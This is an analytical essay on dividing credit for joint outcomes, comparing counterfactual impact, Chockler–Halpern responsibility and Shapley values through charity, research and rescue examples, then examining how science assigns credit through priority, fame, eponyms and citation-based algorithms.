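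This reply is correct, but it excuses the four organisations only if each was necessary. In that case, closing any one of them would save $500 and lose $1,000, while closing all four would save $2,000 and still lose only $1,000. Each organisation therefore looks worth keeping even though the set does not, which leaves the movement on one of Parfit's lower peaks. A donor considering one organisation should ask whether the other three will continue either way. A donor large enough to fund all four should evaluate them together.

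But Savoie's donor signed two pledges, and one might well have been enough. If either organisation could have closed and the donation would still have been made, that organisation's counterfactual impact was zero and its report of $1,000 was false. An organisation that counts every donor it has dealt with cannot tell this case from one in which both organisations were needed. So there are two errors to look for: adding up figures that are each correct, and calling a figure counterfactual without asking what would have happened otherwise.

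Savoie proposed publishing the methods behind impact figures, making them consistent between organisations and having outsiders check them. It also helps to estimate how much sooner something happened, rather than what share of the credit each organisation deserves. An organisation that campaigned for a new law might say that it deserves 40% of the credit, but it is hard to know what that means. How much later the law would have passed without the campaign is also hard to estimate, but the answer is at least a length of time. 80,000 Hours usually treats its effect on a person's career as a change that came between six months and four years sooner, which makes such claims unlikely to add up to more than the total impact.

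### Leverage and funging

Funders also change what other funders do. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) uses "leverage" to mean a charity's influence on how others allocate their money, and "funging", from "fungibility", to mean crowding out money that would otherwise have come from elsewhere. GiveWell (2024) explains the difference with a wedding list. If another guest buys the toaster you had planned to give, her money displaces yours. If other guests buy six of the twelve place settings, you may decide to buy the other six, so their spending has prompted yours.

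In an example that Sempere works through, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on mosquito nets, and this persuades the Gates Foundation to add $400,000. The Gates Foundation would otherwise have spent that money on something half as valuable. If we measure value in dollars' worth of nets, the malaria charity's impact is its own spending plus the change in the value of the other funder's money:

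1,000,000 + (400,000 − 200,000) = 1,200,000

Now reverse the response. The other funder would have spent its $400,000 on nets, but when the charity steps in, it moves the money to the use that is half as valuable:

1,000,000 + (200,000 − 400,000) = 800,000

The charity buys the same number of nets in both cases. With leverage, the two funders' separate impacts add up to $1.6 million, but the total is $1.4 million. With funging, they add up to $1 million, but the total is $1.2 million. Drawing in money can also do harm if the other funder would have spent it on something better than nets.

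GiveWell at first counted all costs equally, whoever paid them. It later discounted some because it thought the resources would probably have been used less productively otherwise. For instance, it counted the time teachers spent handing out deworming tablets at half its value. It also allowed for the possibility that its money was displacing other funders' money, since other funders later paid for some net distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation had considered but not funded.

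These adjustments are right for a single funder facing others who won't react to its policy, but they cause trouble when every funder makes them. Rogstad's *Donor coordination* describes two donors, each willing to fill the same gap in a charity's budget. Each would rather the other paid, so each has a reason to hide their plans and wait. If both wait too long, the charity gets nothing. A research funder that refuses every applicant whom someone else might support is likewise leaving others to pay, and other funders can learn to do the same.

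### When benefits come in steps

The philosophers Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, object that evaluators usually estimate marginal impact by looking at what a charity achieved with its last dollars and assuming that the next dollar will do about as much. Côté and Steuwer call this "myopic marginalism". The assumption works for mosquito nets, because one more net does about as much good as the one before, but it fails when nothing happens until enough people or money have arrived.

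In their example, a farmer named Mnemosyne has a field covered with lumps of hardened magma that take two people to lift. If she hires one worker, sees no result and assumes that a second would be just as useless, she will never clear the field. She needs to consider what two workers could do together.

Unlike Mnemosyne, who knows that two are enough, people trying to change a custom don't know how many they need. Footbinding in China lasted for a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. Before that point, anyone who persuaded one more family to stop would have seen almost no result. Côté and Steuwer conclude that the usual method is biased against work of this kind, and that we often can't compare it reliably with direct aid. They would calculate Shapley values if they could, but that also requires knowing what each possible group would achieve.

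Steps alone don't defeat marginal reasoning, though, as Parfit's discussion of voting makes clear. He took the chance that one vote decides an American presidential election to be about one in a hundred million for a voter in a large, closely fought state. There were then about two hundred million Americans. If the better candidate's victory would benefit each of them by b on average, the expected benefit of voting is:

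200,000,000 × b × 1/100,000,000 = 2b

The vote will almost certainly change nothing, but the rare case in which it does is valuable enough to make up for that.

The same reasoning applies when the number of people needed is unknown. Suppose a change worth 1,000 units will happen once enough people support it, and the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100. The first supporter has a 1% chance of completing the change, an expected impact of 10 units. If sixty people have joined and nothing has happened, the number needed must be between 61 and 100, so the next supporter has a 1 in 40 chance and an expected impact of 25. Even if we had started with a 50% chance that no number of supporters would be enough, the expected impact would still rise, from 5 for the first supporter to about 7 for the sixty-first.

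Côté and Steuwer would answer that nobody is justified in assigning those probabilities, because we may not know how many people a change needs or whether a similar change in another country is any guide. This is a serious difficulty, and it also affects research that yields nothing until every part is complete. But the objection also applies to an evaluator who assumes that the next dollar will do as much as the last, since that assumption is also a guess about the probabilities.

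### Degree of responsibility

Counterfactual impact makes no distinction between someone whose contribution was one of two that would each have been enough and someone whose contribution was one of a thousand. Both get zero. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that separates them. Let k be the smallest number of other facts we would have to change before the outcome depended on this person. If the person is a cause of the outcome, then:

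degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

A person who is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of zero. Suppose a candidate wins 11–0. Five votes would have to change, making the result 6–5, before each remaining supporter became decisive, so each of the eleven has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5, each of the six would have had a degree of 1. On this measure, Newton and Leibniz get 1/2 each.

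These degrees are not shares, so they need not add up to 1. The eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6, and each of the four rescuers in Parfit's second mission has a degree of 1.

The measure also distinguishes a cause from a backup. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. The outcome depends on Suzy's throw only if we remove Billy's, so her degree of responsibility is 1/2. Billy's is 0 because his rock never hit the bottle. In the GPT-2 case, where the first release does all the damage, the first person gets 1/10 and the other nine get 0. If researcher A publishes a result while researcher B has a draft that would soon have been ready, A gets 1/2 and B gets 0. With three such rivals, A would get 1/4.

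But the answer depends on how we describe the outcome. If B would have published four years later, A's degree is 1 when the outcome is having the result this year, because that depends on A alone, and 1/2 when the outcome is having it within ten years. The measure doesn't account for how much those four years were worth.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility, defining it as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to have, given what they knew or ought to have known. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, that marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0. Since none of them knows who has the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) also discusses a refined account of causes that considers what is normal or typical, because this affects which causes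 people pick out.

The two authors did not intend their definition to settle moral questions, and they deliberately left out the other things a person could have done. It therefore works poorly for deciding what to do. In Parfit's first mission, five people on a platform that needs four would each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for saving a hundred lives, which amounts to fifty lives each. Because fifty is more than ten, anyone trying to maximise the lives they were responsible for saving would join the other four and leave ten people elsewhere to die.

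## Dividing an outcome into shares with the Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced a way to divide a group's achievement into shares that always add up to the total, which counterfactual impacts often don't. If contributors join a project one at a time, each can be credited with the amount by which the total rises when they join. This amount depends on who is already there, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order of joining to get each person's share, now called their Shapley value. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an advance assessment of a player's prospects in a game with several players.

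Let v(S) be the value that a group S would produce without anyone else, and let n be the number of contributors. The Shapley value of person i is:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all groups S that leave out i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of people in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the people in S come before i. The second is what i adds to S.

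### Three researchers, six orders

Suppose researcher A invents an imaging technique worth 30 units by itself. B uses it to study nerve cells, which adds 60, and C uses it to study plants, which adds 30. Without the technique, B and C can produce nothing, separately or together. So A alone produces 30 units, A and B together 90, A and C together 60, and all three 120.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
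|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **75** | **30** | **15** |

The shares add up to 120. The counterfactual impacts are 120 for A, 60 for B and 30 for C, which add up to 210.

A quicker way to get the same answer is to let A keep the 30 that needed nobody else, split the 60 equally with B, and split the other 30 equally with C. Under the Shapley value, the members of a group always share equally any gain beyond what its smaller subgroups could produce. If two people duplicate each other's work, the joint gain is negative and they share the loss equally, so Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus.

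Shapley showed that his rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the total. Symmetry means that two people who would add the same amount to every group get the same share. The null-player axiom means that someone who would add nothing to any group gets nothing. Additivity means that a person's share of two projects together equals the sum of their shares in each.

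The null-player axiom cannot be derived from the other three, although Nuño Sempere says in *Shapley values* that it can. Dividing every total equally satisfies the other three axioms but violates this one. If a fourth person, D, joined A, B and C and did nothing, equal division would give D 30 units instead of the zero that the axiom requires.

### The case for using it

In his 2019 post, subtitled "Better than counterfactuals", Sempere objects that counterfactual reasoning harms cooperation, as well as producing sums that are too large or too small. Alice could wait until Bob has paid his half of project P, treat his money as given, and claim all 15 units. The Shapley value doesn't depend on who actually paid first, so she would gain no credit by waiting.

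In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state with 10 million people spends $60 million and vaccinates 30% of them. A charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, which raises the figure to 35%. The reminders would have been useless without the state's clinics, so the state's counterfactual impact is 3.5 million vaccinations and the charity's is 500,000. These add up to 4 million, although only 3.5 million people were vaccinated. The Shapley values are 3.25 million for the state and 250,000 for the charity. The charity still looks far cheaper, at $0.40 per vaccination against about $18 for the state.

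Shares can also reveal waste that doesn't appear in each organisation's own figures. If Savoie's four organisations were all necessary for the $1,000 donation, each gets a share of $250, half the $500 it spent. This is useful to a donor deciding whether to fund all four, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to close only one.

Sempere admits that an organisation that reports Shapley values will look worse than competitors that report counterfactual impacts. If four parties are each necessary to save a life and each spends $5,000, each party's cost per life saved is $5,000 by counterfactual impact but $20,000 by Shapley value, which credits each with a quarter of the life.

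### One post and seven applicants

Sempere also applies the rule to hiring. In the example, an organisation creates a job in which one person can produce 100 units, and n equally good applicants have nothing else to do. Each applicant has a counterfactual impact of zero, because another would have taken the job, and the organisation has a counterfactual impact of 100.

To find the Shapley values, consider when each party makes a difference. The organisation adds 100 unless it comes first, when there is nobody yet to hire. It comes first in one order out of n + 1. An applicant adds 100 only if the organisation comes first and that applicant comes second. So, as fractions of the 100 units:

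organisation's share = n/(n + 1)

each applicant's share = 1/(n(n + 1))

With seven applicants, the organisation gets 87.5 units and each applicant gets about 1.8. Sempere's post gives 85.71 and 2.38, which are the correct figures for six applicants. He also conjectured that with n applicants the organisation's share is (n − 1)/n, which is off by one. For a single applicant, this formula would give the organisation nothing, but the post correctly divides the impact equally in that case.

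The six applicants the organisation rejects get the same 1.8 units as the one it hires. This is strange if the shares are meant as credit for work, and it differs from Chockler and Halpern's measure, which gives zero to a backup who never acted.

Sempere's inference that much of a job's impact belongs to whoever created it assumes that the applicants would otherwise be idle. If each could do other work worth 60, filling the post would raise the total by only 40, and the organisation's share would fall from 87.5 to 35. Each applicant's share would be 60.7, nearly all of it for the work they could do elsewhere. Good AI researchers or biologists are rarely idle, so the second calculation fits most real vacancies better.

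### Does a larger share mean a larger total?

Sempere argues that if everyone maximises their own Shapley value per dollar, they will together achieve the most per dollar. His informal proof treats each dollar as a separate contributor. People fund the projects with the highest Shapley value per dollar first and work down, which he takes to be the best order overall.

A case with two researchers is enough to refute this. A project is worth 100 and needs only one person. The first researcher is working on it. The second, who is equally capable, could join or could do separate work worth 40. Sempere compared Alice and Bob's options by working out the shares in each scenario separately, and the same method gives:

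| The second researcher | First researcher's share | Second researcher's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the project | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Does separate work | 100 | 40 | 140 |

Someone who wants the largest share will join for 50 rather than do the separate work for 40, and the world will lose 40 units. Counterfactual impact gives the right answer here, since joining adds nothing and the separate work adds 40.

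The proof wrongly treats the Shapley value of a dollar as the amount that dollar will add. The second researcher's share of 50 is the average of the 100 they would add if they arrived first and the 0 they would add if they arrived second. But the first researcher is already at work, so only the 0 matters for the decision.

The loss grows with the number of people. Suppose ten researchers could each do separate work worth 9, or join a shared project that is worth 100 and needs only one of them. A tenth of the shared project is worth 10, so all ten will join it. The total will be 100, instead of the 181 they would produce if one did the project and the other nine worked separately.

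Parfit's first rescue mission has the same structure. You can take one of the four places on the platform, but if you go elsewhere to save the ten people, a fifth person will take your place. The five potential rescuers are interchangeable in saving the miners, so each has a Shapley value of 20 of the hundred lives. Someone who wants the largest share will choose those 20 over the ten they could save elsewhere, and the ten people will die. Parfit's objection to equal shares therefore applies fully to the Shapley value.

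Another counterexample came up in the comments on *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, an essay that calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value where people cooperate. Suppose a vaccine is worth 8 units, each attempt to produce it costs 2, and each of the three teams from the earlier example has a 50% chance of success. The expected benefit after costs is 2 if one or two teams try, but 1 if all three do. With three teams trying, each has a Shapley value of one third, which is more than the zero it would get by not trying, so all three go ahead and halve the expected benefit.

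Another commenter replied that a team would compare its share with its other options, not with doing nothing. That is reasonable, but the third team's best option may well be to do nothing and save the money. The essay's author eventually agreed that Shapley values were the wrong tool, but rejected the advice to "just model counterfactuals better" because it gives no guidance on how to cooperate.

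### Putting the alternatives into the calculation

The best defence of the Shapley value is that these calculations leave out what people could have done instead. According to *Fair Division by Contribution* (2026), when the economist Hervé Moulin applied the rule to dividing resources, he defined a group's value as the most its members could achieve with them. Sempere does something similar for the malaria charity that draws in money from the Gates Foundation. Once he allows for the good that money would otherwise have done, the charity's share is $1.1 million and the foundation's is $300,000.

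Each of the two researchers could produce 100 alone, so each has a value of 100 without the other, and only the pair's total depends on what the second researcher chooses. If the second researcher joins the first, the total is 100 and they get 50 each. If the second does separate work, the total is 140 and they get 70 each, so the second researcher now has a reason to do the separate work.

The same change deals with Parfit's case. You add 10 if you come first, second or third in the order, because you could save the ten people, and 100 if you come fourth. If you come last, the other four can already save the miners, so you add nothing by joining them but 10 by saving the ten. Your average is therefore 26 if you join the others and 28 if you save the ten.

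In fact this defence works for any number of people. The total for the whole group, v(N), affects your share only through the orders in which you come last, which are one in n. So if the values of all smaller groups stay the same:

φ_i = constant + v(N)/n

Anything that raises the total by 10 raises each person's share by 10/n. So people who maximise their own shares will choose whatever makes the total largest, as Sempere claimed.

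But the shares are now unnecessary. To find the option with the largest share, you first have to know which option has the largest total, and then you can just choose that option. With other people's choices fixed, it is also the option with the largest counterfactual impact. The new calculation also brings back the problem that Sempere wanted to solve. If Alice and Bob are both giving to P, and Alice alone switches to Q, her share drops from 7.5 to 5, so she stays with P, as she would if she were maximising her counterfactual impact.

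Sempere's original method leads Alice and Bob to the better pair of projects, but it can go wrong if one of them has already decided. If Bob's $1,000 has gone to P and he can't get it back, Alice would compare a share of 7.5 for completing P with 10 for funding Q. She would choose Q, even though funding Q adds 10 and completing P adds 15. Alice can avoid this mistake by treating Bob's payment as fixed and removing him from the list of players. She is then the only player, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact. The axioms don't determine whose choices are still open, so someone has to decide that before calculating the shares.

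### Better credit for worse work

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, prove that the conflict between fair shares and good choices arises under many rules besides Shapley's. They consider a creator who can reach the same result in several ways. For example, Euler derived the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 in 1735 using Newton's identities, but a later proof relies on Pythagoras's theorem. A programmer can also build on someone else's software library or write everything from scratch.

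Suppose the programmer's own version would be worth 60. The version built on the library would be worth 100, and needs both the programmer and the library's author. The programmer's Shapley value is 60 for the first version and 50 for the second. A programmer who wants credit will therefore write their own version, even though it is worth less.

Doron-Arad and Mossel give a more extreme example, where the creator's own version is worth almost nothing and the better one depends entirely on someone else. The creator gets a little credit for the bad version and none for the good one, so fair credit can favour the worst option however much better the other one is. This assumes that choosing the good version doesn't count as a contribution, which seems harsh. The milder example with 60 and 100 doesn't need that assumption.

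Their theorem replaces additivity with a weaker condition, submodularity. For any two value functions v and w:

φ(v ∨ w) + φ(v ∧ w) ≤ φ(v) + φ(w)

Here v ∨ w takes the larger of the two values for each group, and v ∧ w the smaller. Roughly, overlapping contributions shouldn't earn extra credit when we consider them together. The theorem is that if the creator has at least two options, no rule that satisfies efficiency, submodularity and the null-player axiom always leads the creator to the most valuable option.

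The proof has two parts. First, a rule that considers only the version the creator actually made fails, because in the extreme case it must give the creator nothing for the good version. Second, any rule that satisfies efficiency and submodularity can consider only that version. The unused versions produced nothing, so efficiency leaves no credit to hand out for them. Submodularity stops anyone from getting more than they would for the actual version alone, and since the total is the same either way, nobody can get less.

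The second researcher, who earns 50 by joining and 40 by working separately, is in the creator's position. Any rule that meets these conditions and depends only on what the two researchers actually did will sometimes reward the wrong choice.

Doron-Arad and Mossel give a rule that works if we give up submodularity. It divides the value equally among everyone who would contribute to at least one possible version. The programmer gets 30 for writing from scratch and 50 for using the library, and so uses the library. But if the programmer ignores the library anyway, its author still gets 30. Someone who would have added one line to a version that nobody made also gets a full share. Doron-Arad and Mossel liken this to acknowledgements and citations, which name relevant earlier work without quantifying its contribution.

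The theorem is compatible with the defence based on outside options, because it takes the value of each group as given. Doron-Arad and Mossel note that one may still use counterfactuals to set those values.

### One agency or ten

Even for dividing credit after the event, the shares depend on whom we count as a player. Sempere reworks his vaccination example with ten government agencies in place of one government, each of them necessary and each spending $6 million. The ten share the first 3 million vaccinations equally, and all eleven parties share the additional 500,000:

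each agency = 3,000,000/10 + 500,000/11 ≈ 345,000

charity = 500,000/11 ≈ 45,000

The charity's share has fallen from 250,000 to 45,000, and its cost per vaccination has risen from $0.40 to $2.20, even though nobody has done anything differently. The charity's counterfactual impact is 500,000 in both cases.

Under the Shapley value, a contributor can gain by being counted as several. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) examines this problem for data suppliers. If two suppliers are both necessary, each gets half. If one of them registers under k names and makes every name necessary, that supplier's total share becomes k/(k + 1), which is two thirds for two names and 91% for ten. The paper proves that no rule can both match the Shapley value for every submitted list of names and remove the gain from splitting. A laboratory working with one outside theorist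 would gain in the same way by listing its ten members separately.

Another rule, the Banzhaf value, gives every group the same weight instead of averaging over orders. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) credits the game theorist Lehrer with showing that merging two players into one leaves their combined Banzhaf value unchanged. But the shares need not add up to the total. If one of two necessary suppliers splits into two parts that are both necessary, each of the three gets a quarter. The supplier who split still has a half, but the other supplier's share drops from a half to a quarter, and the remaining quarter goes to nobody.

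Sharing each joint gain equally is also a choice. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) calculates shares for the databases, calculations and teams of AI agents that contribute to a search for new materials. It compares the equal split with rules that weight the members, for instance by how little computing they use. Changing the rule altered one member's contribution by as much as 0.26, when the whole team's gain was 0.57. Regrouping the members never altered a contribution by more than 0.043. The same two members stayed in the top three, or tied for third, under all six rules. So a ranking may stay the same even when the percentages change, at least in a project where one can rerun the calculation without a given member.

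### Groups that never formed

The calculation grows quickly with the number of people. *LandscapeSHAP* (2026), which applies the rule to data analysis, gives the number of groups to average over for each person as 2^(n − 1), which is 4 for three people, 512 for ten and more than 500 million for thirty. This is the easier problem, because one can draw orders at random instead of listing them all. If a project needs all ten of its people to succeed, a thousand random orders will usually put each person's share within two percentage points of the true 10%.

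Finding out what each group would have produced is much harder. A project with ten people has 1,023 possible groups, and we observe the output of only one. To find everyone's counterfactual impact, we need to estimate the output of ten more groups, each missing one person. For the Shapley values, we need estimates for all 1,022 unobserved groups, including groups of two or three people that nobody considered forming.

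Mistakes about these groups change the shares. If A alone would have made 60 units from the imaging technique, rather than 30, A's share rises from 75 to 85, and B and C lose 5 each. All three counterfactual impacts stay the same. Calculating Shapley values therefore takes more guesses about alternative histories than calculating counterfactual impact, the measure they are supposed to improve on, and many of those histories are further from what happened.

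Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh (2026), in *From Citations to Contributions*, ran into this problem when they tried to divide the credit for a research paper between its own ideas and the earlier work it cites. In principle, the paper and its references are the players. But calculating their shares requires knowing what the paper would have looked like with every possible selection of its references, and only one version of the paper exists.

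They therefore divide up the text instead. The paper starts with a score of 1, which a language model distributes among the sections, then among the paragraphs, and finally among passages that discuss cited work. The parts always add up to the whole. Suppose the methods section gets 40% of the paper, one paragraph gets 25% of that section, and a passage citing two earlier works gets 30% of the paragraph. Each of the two works then receives:

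0.40 × 0.25 × 0.30 / 2 = 1.5%

Each paper in a collection keeps the credit for its original part and passes the rest to the works it cites, which do the same. In a trial with 17 papers, a 2014 paper on machine translation that three of the others cited received 47.5% of the credit that passed between papers. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, had six citations but received only 12.2%. Ebrahimi and colleagues warn that these figures depend on which 17 papers they included.

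They also asked people to score the sections of 50 papers that they had written or whose subject they knew, and to name each paper's four most foundational references. When the same people scored the sections again, their two rankings had an average correlation of 0.89. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with the first human ranking, and the best small model tested reached 0.67. There was far less agreement about references. On average, Claude's top four included only 1.7 of the four that the person had chosen. After seeing a model's suggestions, people said in about 78% of cases that they would now include at least one, though they may simply have been swayed by them.

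Ebrahimi and colleagues had no human scores for the full division of credit among references, so they could only compare language models with one another. They also partly determined the answer in advance by instructing the model to expect 80–95% of a paragraph that summarises earlier methods to come from cited work, and at most 15% of one that presents a new algorithm.

The method avoids imaginary groups by measuring the effect of deleting text. The human scorers had to ask how much of the paper's contribution would disappear if a section were deleted. That is a counterfactual question about the text rather than the research. If a cited theorem had been easy to prove another way, deleting the passage would still leave a gap in the paper, although without the theorem the researchers would have lost perhaps an afternoon. And an idea that made the whole project possible may get a single sentence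 in the introduction, so deleting that sentence might seem to remove little of the contribution.

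## How science assigns credit, and where credit departs from difference made

Scientists rarely work out what would have happened without a colleague before giving that colleague credit. They give credit through citations, prizes, jobs and the naming of discoveries, and none of these customs developed as a way to measure impact.

### The reward for being first

In 1957 Robert Merton, the sociologist who collected cases of multiple discovery, described what is now called the priority rule, which gives credit for a discovery to whoever announces it first. He argued that even modest scientists have fought bitterly over who was first because science rewards originality.

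The size of the lead hardly matters under this rule. Suppose again that a result is worth 10 units a year. A is credited as the discoverer whether A publishes two weeks before B, a lead worth about 0.4 units, or twenty years before B, a lead worth 200.

If a scientist gets credit for the full value of a discovery, only part of that credit matches the difference they made, because a rival would eventually have made the same discovery. At a discount rate of 3%, that part falls from 75% to 11% as the average wait for a rival shrinks from a century to four years. Credit is therefore most inflated where rivals are closest, which gives scientists who want credit a reason to work on problems that others would solve almost as soon without them.

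The philosopher Michael Strevens defended the priority rule in 2003, arguing that it makes sense to reward only the first discovery because a second adds little for society. This is roughly right about the loser, whose paper may only confirm the result, but the rule exaggerates the winner's contribution. In practice the loser also gets some credit, as Hill and Stein found when they counted citations to the losers of races in structural biology.

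### Famous names and wrong names

In 1968 Merton described another distortion, the Matthew effect, in which a famous scientist gets more credit than an unknown one for similar work. He named it after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Merton's effect is narrower than the career advantage that Bol and colleagues measured. Much of his evidence came from interviews that the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman had conducted with Nobel laureates, and he later admitted that she should have been his coauthor.

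Citations follow the same pattern. Mazloumian, Eom and colleagues (2011), in *How Citation Boosts Promote Scientific Paradigm Shifts and Nobel Prizes*, analysed several million citations and found that when a scientist publishes a landmark paper, people also cite that scientist's earlier papers more, even though those papers have not changed. Some of the new readers may have found useful work that had been neglected, but citation counts can't separate this from the effect of the scientist's fame.

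A famous coauthor can also make a difference without contributing much to the discovery. In the Nautilus article *The Problem with Scientific Credit*, the network scientist Albert-László Barabási writes that adding his name to a junior colleague's paper makes other scientists more likely to read it, but also makes them associate the discovery with him. If the paper would otherwise have gone unread for ten years, his name may have had a large counterfactual impact on when people used the result without affecting when it was discovered.

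Prejudice also affects credit. Barabási describes research on economists in which solo papers improved women's chances of tenure as much as men's, but joint papers helped women far less, and papers written only with men hardly helped them at all. Differences in productivity or quality did not explain the gap. When tenure committees couldn't see who had done the work, they seem to have assumed that the men had.

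The names of discoveries are an even less reliable guide to who made them. In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. He called this Stigler's law of eponymy and credited it to Merton, so that the law would apply to itself. The bell curve, for example, is often named after Carl Friedrich Gauss, but Abraham de Moivre published it in 1733, 44 years before Gauss was born.

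The law is an exaggeration, and Mendel's laws are an exception to it. But even when a discovery is named after the right person, the name can be a poor measure of that person's impact. Biologists ignored Mendel's work until others had made similar findings. Someone who rediscovers a forgotten result and persuades people to use it may have made more difference than the person who found it first.

### Tools, data and dead ends

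Credit often passes over people whose work others build on. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. They trained it on the Protein Data Bank, which structural biologists had been filling for decades. AlphaFold would have been little different if any one of those biologists had not contributed, but if none of them had, there would have been almost nothing to train it on. At most three people can share the prize, so it cannot recognise such a group.

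People whose attempts fail get even less credit. Suppose four laboratories would each spend a year on the same dead end. If the first one reports its failure, it saves the other three a year of work each. But no discovery will carry its name, and the others have little reason to cite a method they never used.

Each author listed on a paper can usually count the whole paper as an achievement. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price objected to this. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* quotes his proposal to divide the credit equally among the authors unless there is evidence for some other split. Equal shares at least add up to one paper, but dividing credit this way is the Share-of-the-Total View that Parfit rejected.

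### Inferring credit from citations

Scientists seem to agree on who deserves the main credit for a joint paper, even when it isn't clear from the author list. The paper that reported the discovery of the W and Z particles had 137 authors, and the Nobel Prize went to the 105th and the 126th, Carlo Rubbia and Simon van der Meer. In 2014 Barabási and the computer scientist Hua-Wei Shen published an algorithm meant to infer this shared opinion from citations.

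It starts with the joint paper, p₀, and finds every later paper that cites it. It then lists all the other papers, p₁, p₂ and so on, that those later papers cite. Let s_j be the number of later papers that cite both p₀ and p_j. For p₀ itself, s₀ is simply its number of citations. Each paper's s_j is divided equally among its authors, so let a_ij be one divided by the number of authors of p_j if person i is among them, and zero if not. The credit of person i is:

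c_i = Σ_j a_ij s_j

Dividing c_i by the total for all the authors of p₀ gives that person's share.

Suppose Dana and Eli write a paper together, and ten later papers cite it. Six of the ten also cite a paper that Dana wrote alone, and three cite one that Eli wrote with two other people. Dana's credit is 10/2 + 6 = 11, and Eli's is 10/2 + 3/3 = 6, so Dana gets 65% of the credit. Dana then leaves research, while Eli keeps publishing. Twenty more papers each cite the joint paper and a new paper that Eli wrote alone. Dana's credit is now 30/2 + 6 = 21 and Eli's is 30/2 + 1 + 20 = 36, so Dana's share has fallen to 37%, although what each of them did for the joint paper has not changed.

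Something similar happened to a 1985 paper on trapping and cooling atoms with lasers. According to Nautilus, the algorithm at first gave 79% of the credit to Arthur Ashkin, the best-known of its five authors, and 5% to Steven Chu. Chu continued to publish important papers on the subject and Ashkin did not, so the credit gradually moved to Chu, who shared the Nobel Prize for this work in 1997.

Shen and Barabási tested the algorithm on 63 Nobel-winning papers with several authors, and it identified the laureates in 51 of them, or 81%. That is impressive for a method that uses no information about who had the idea or did the experiments. But the test only measures how well the algorithm predicts a committee's opinion. The committee's members read the same literature and hear the same talk as the scientists whose citations the algorithm counts, so the algorithm and the committee can agree and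 both be wrong about who mattered.

### The case of Douglas Prasher

The algorithm and the Nobel committee disagreed about green fluorescent protein, among other cases. The 2008 chemistry prize went to Osamu Shimomura, who had found the protein, and to Martin Chalfie and Roger Tsien, who had turned it into a tool. The algorithm ranked Douglas Prasher first. Barabási's group had trouble finding Prasher because he had not published a paper for nearly a decade and was driving a courtesy van for a Toyota dealer in Huntsville, Alabama.

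Prasher had been the first to clone the gene for the protein and saw how useful it could be to biologists, but few of his colleagues took the idea seriously. After a funder turned down his grant application, he withdrew from his tenure review and left his job. Before leaving, he sent the cloned gene to Chalfie and Tsien, the only scientists who had written to him about it. Chalfie used it to make proteins glow in a roundworm, which Prasher had planned to try next, and Tsien produced versions in other colours.

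Barabási concludes that scientists give credit for teamwork according to perception and not performance. This fairly describes what his algorithm measures, but it doesn't quite explain why Prasher missed the prize. Barabási says that Chalfie and Tsien became the face of the discovery once Prasher had gone. But if the researchers who used the protein had forgotten Prasher, their citations would not have put him first. They seem to have disagreed with the Nobel committee.

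Prasher's counterfactual impact depends on how much later someone else would have cloned the gene, which we can't learn from either view. His colleagues' lack of interest suggests a long delay. But Chalfie and Tsien wanted the gene enough to write to a stranger for it, and might have cloned it themselves or found someone who could. If that had taken three years, Prasher gave biologists one of their most useful tools three years sooner. Chalfie's contribution may have saved less time, since several laboratories were trying the protein as a marker around then.

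So the algorithm may have ranked Prasher correctly by difference made, but only by luck, because it would have given him the same share even if ten other laboratories had been about to clone the gene. It also gives no separate credit for his decision to mail the samples, although much of his impact may have depended on it.

### Whether people care about replacements

Experiments in *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) suggest that people think replaceability matters, even if credit ignores it. Participants imagined a village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. Three craftspeople had built a ship together. Three other carpenters and three other blacksmiths could have stepped in, but only one other tailor. Participants were asked how responsible each of the three builders was for the ship.

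All three were necessary on the day and did equal work, so a measure based only on what happened treats them alike. Wu and Gerstenberg's model instead estimates the probability that the ship would not have been built if a given person had needed replacing. If each of k possible replacements is independently available with probability p, this is:

(1 − p)^k

With p at one half, it is 12.5% for the carpenter and 50% for the tailor, so the model holds the tailor more responsible.

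The first experiment varied the number of replacements, and the second varied how likely each was to be available. The third also varied how likely the original contributor was to need replacing. The model fit people's judgements well, and better than models based only on what had actually happened. The same was true when the contributors were physical objects instead of people.

The participants knew exactly how many other tailors there were. A scientist who reads a paper knows who wrote it but usually has no idea who else could have, and so can't apply the same instinct. This lack of information is probably a better explanation than indifference for why credit ignores replacements.

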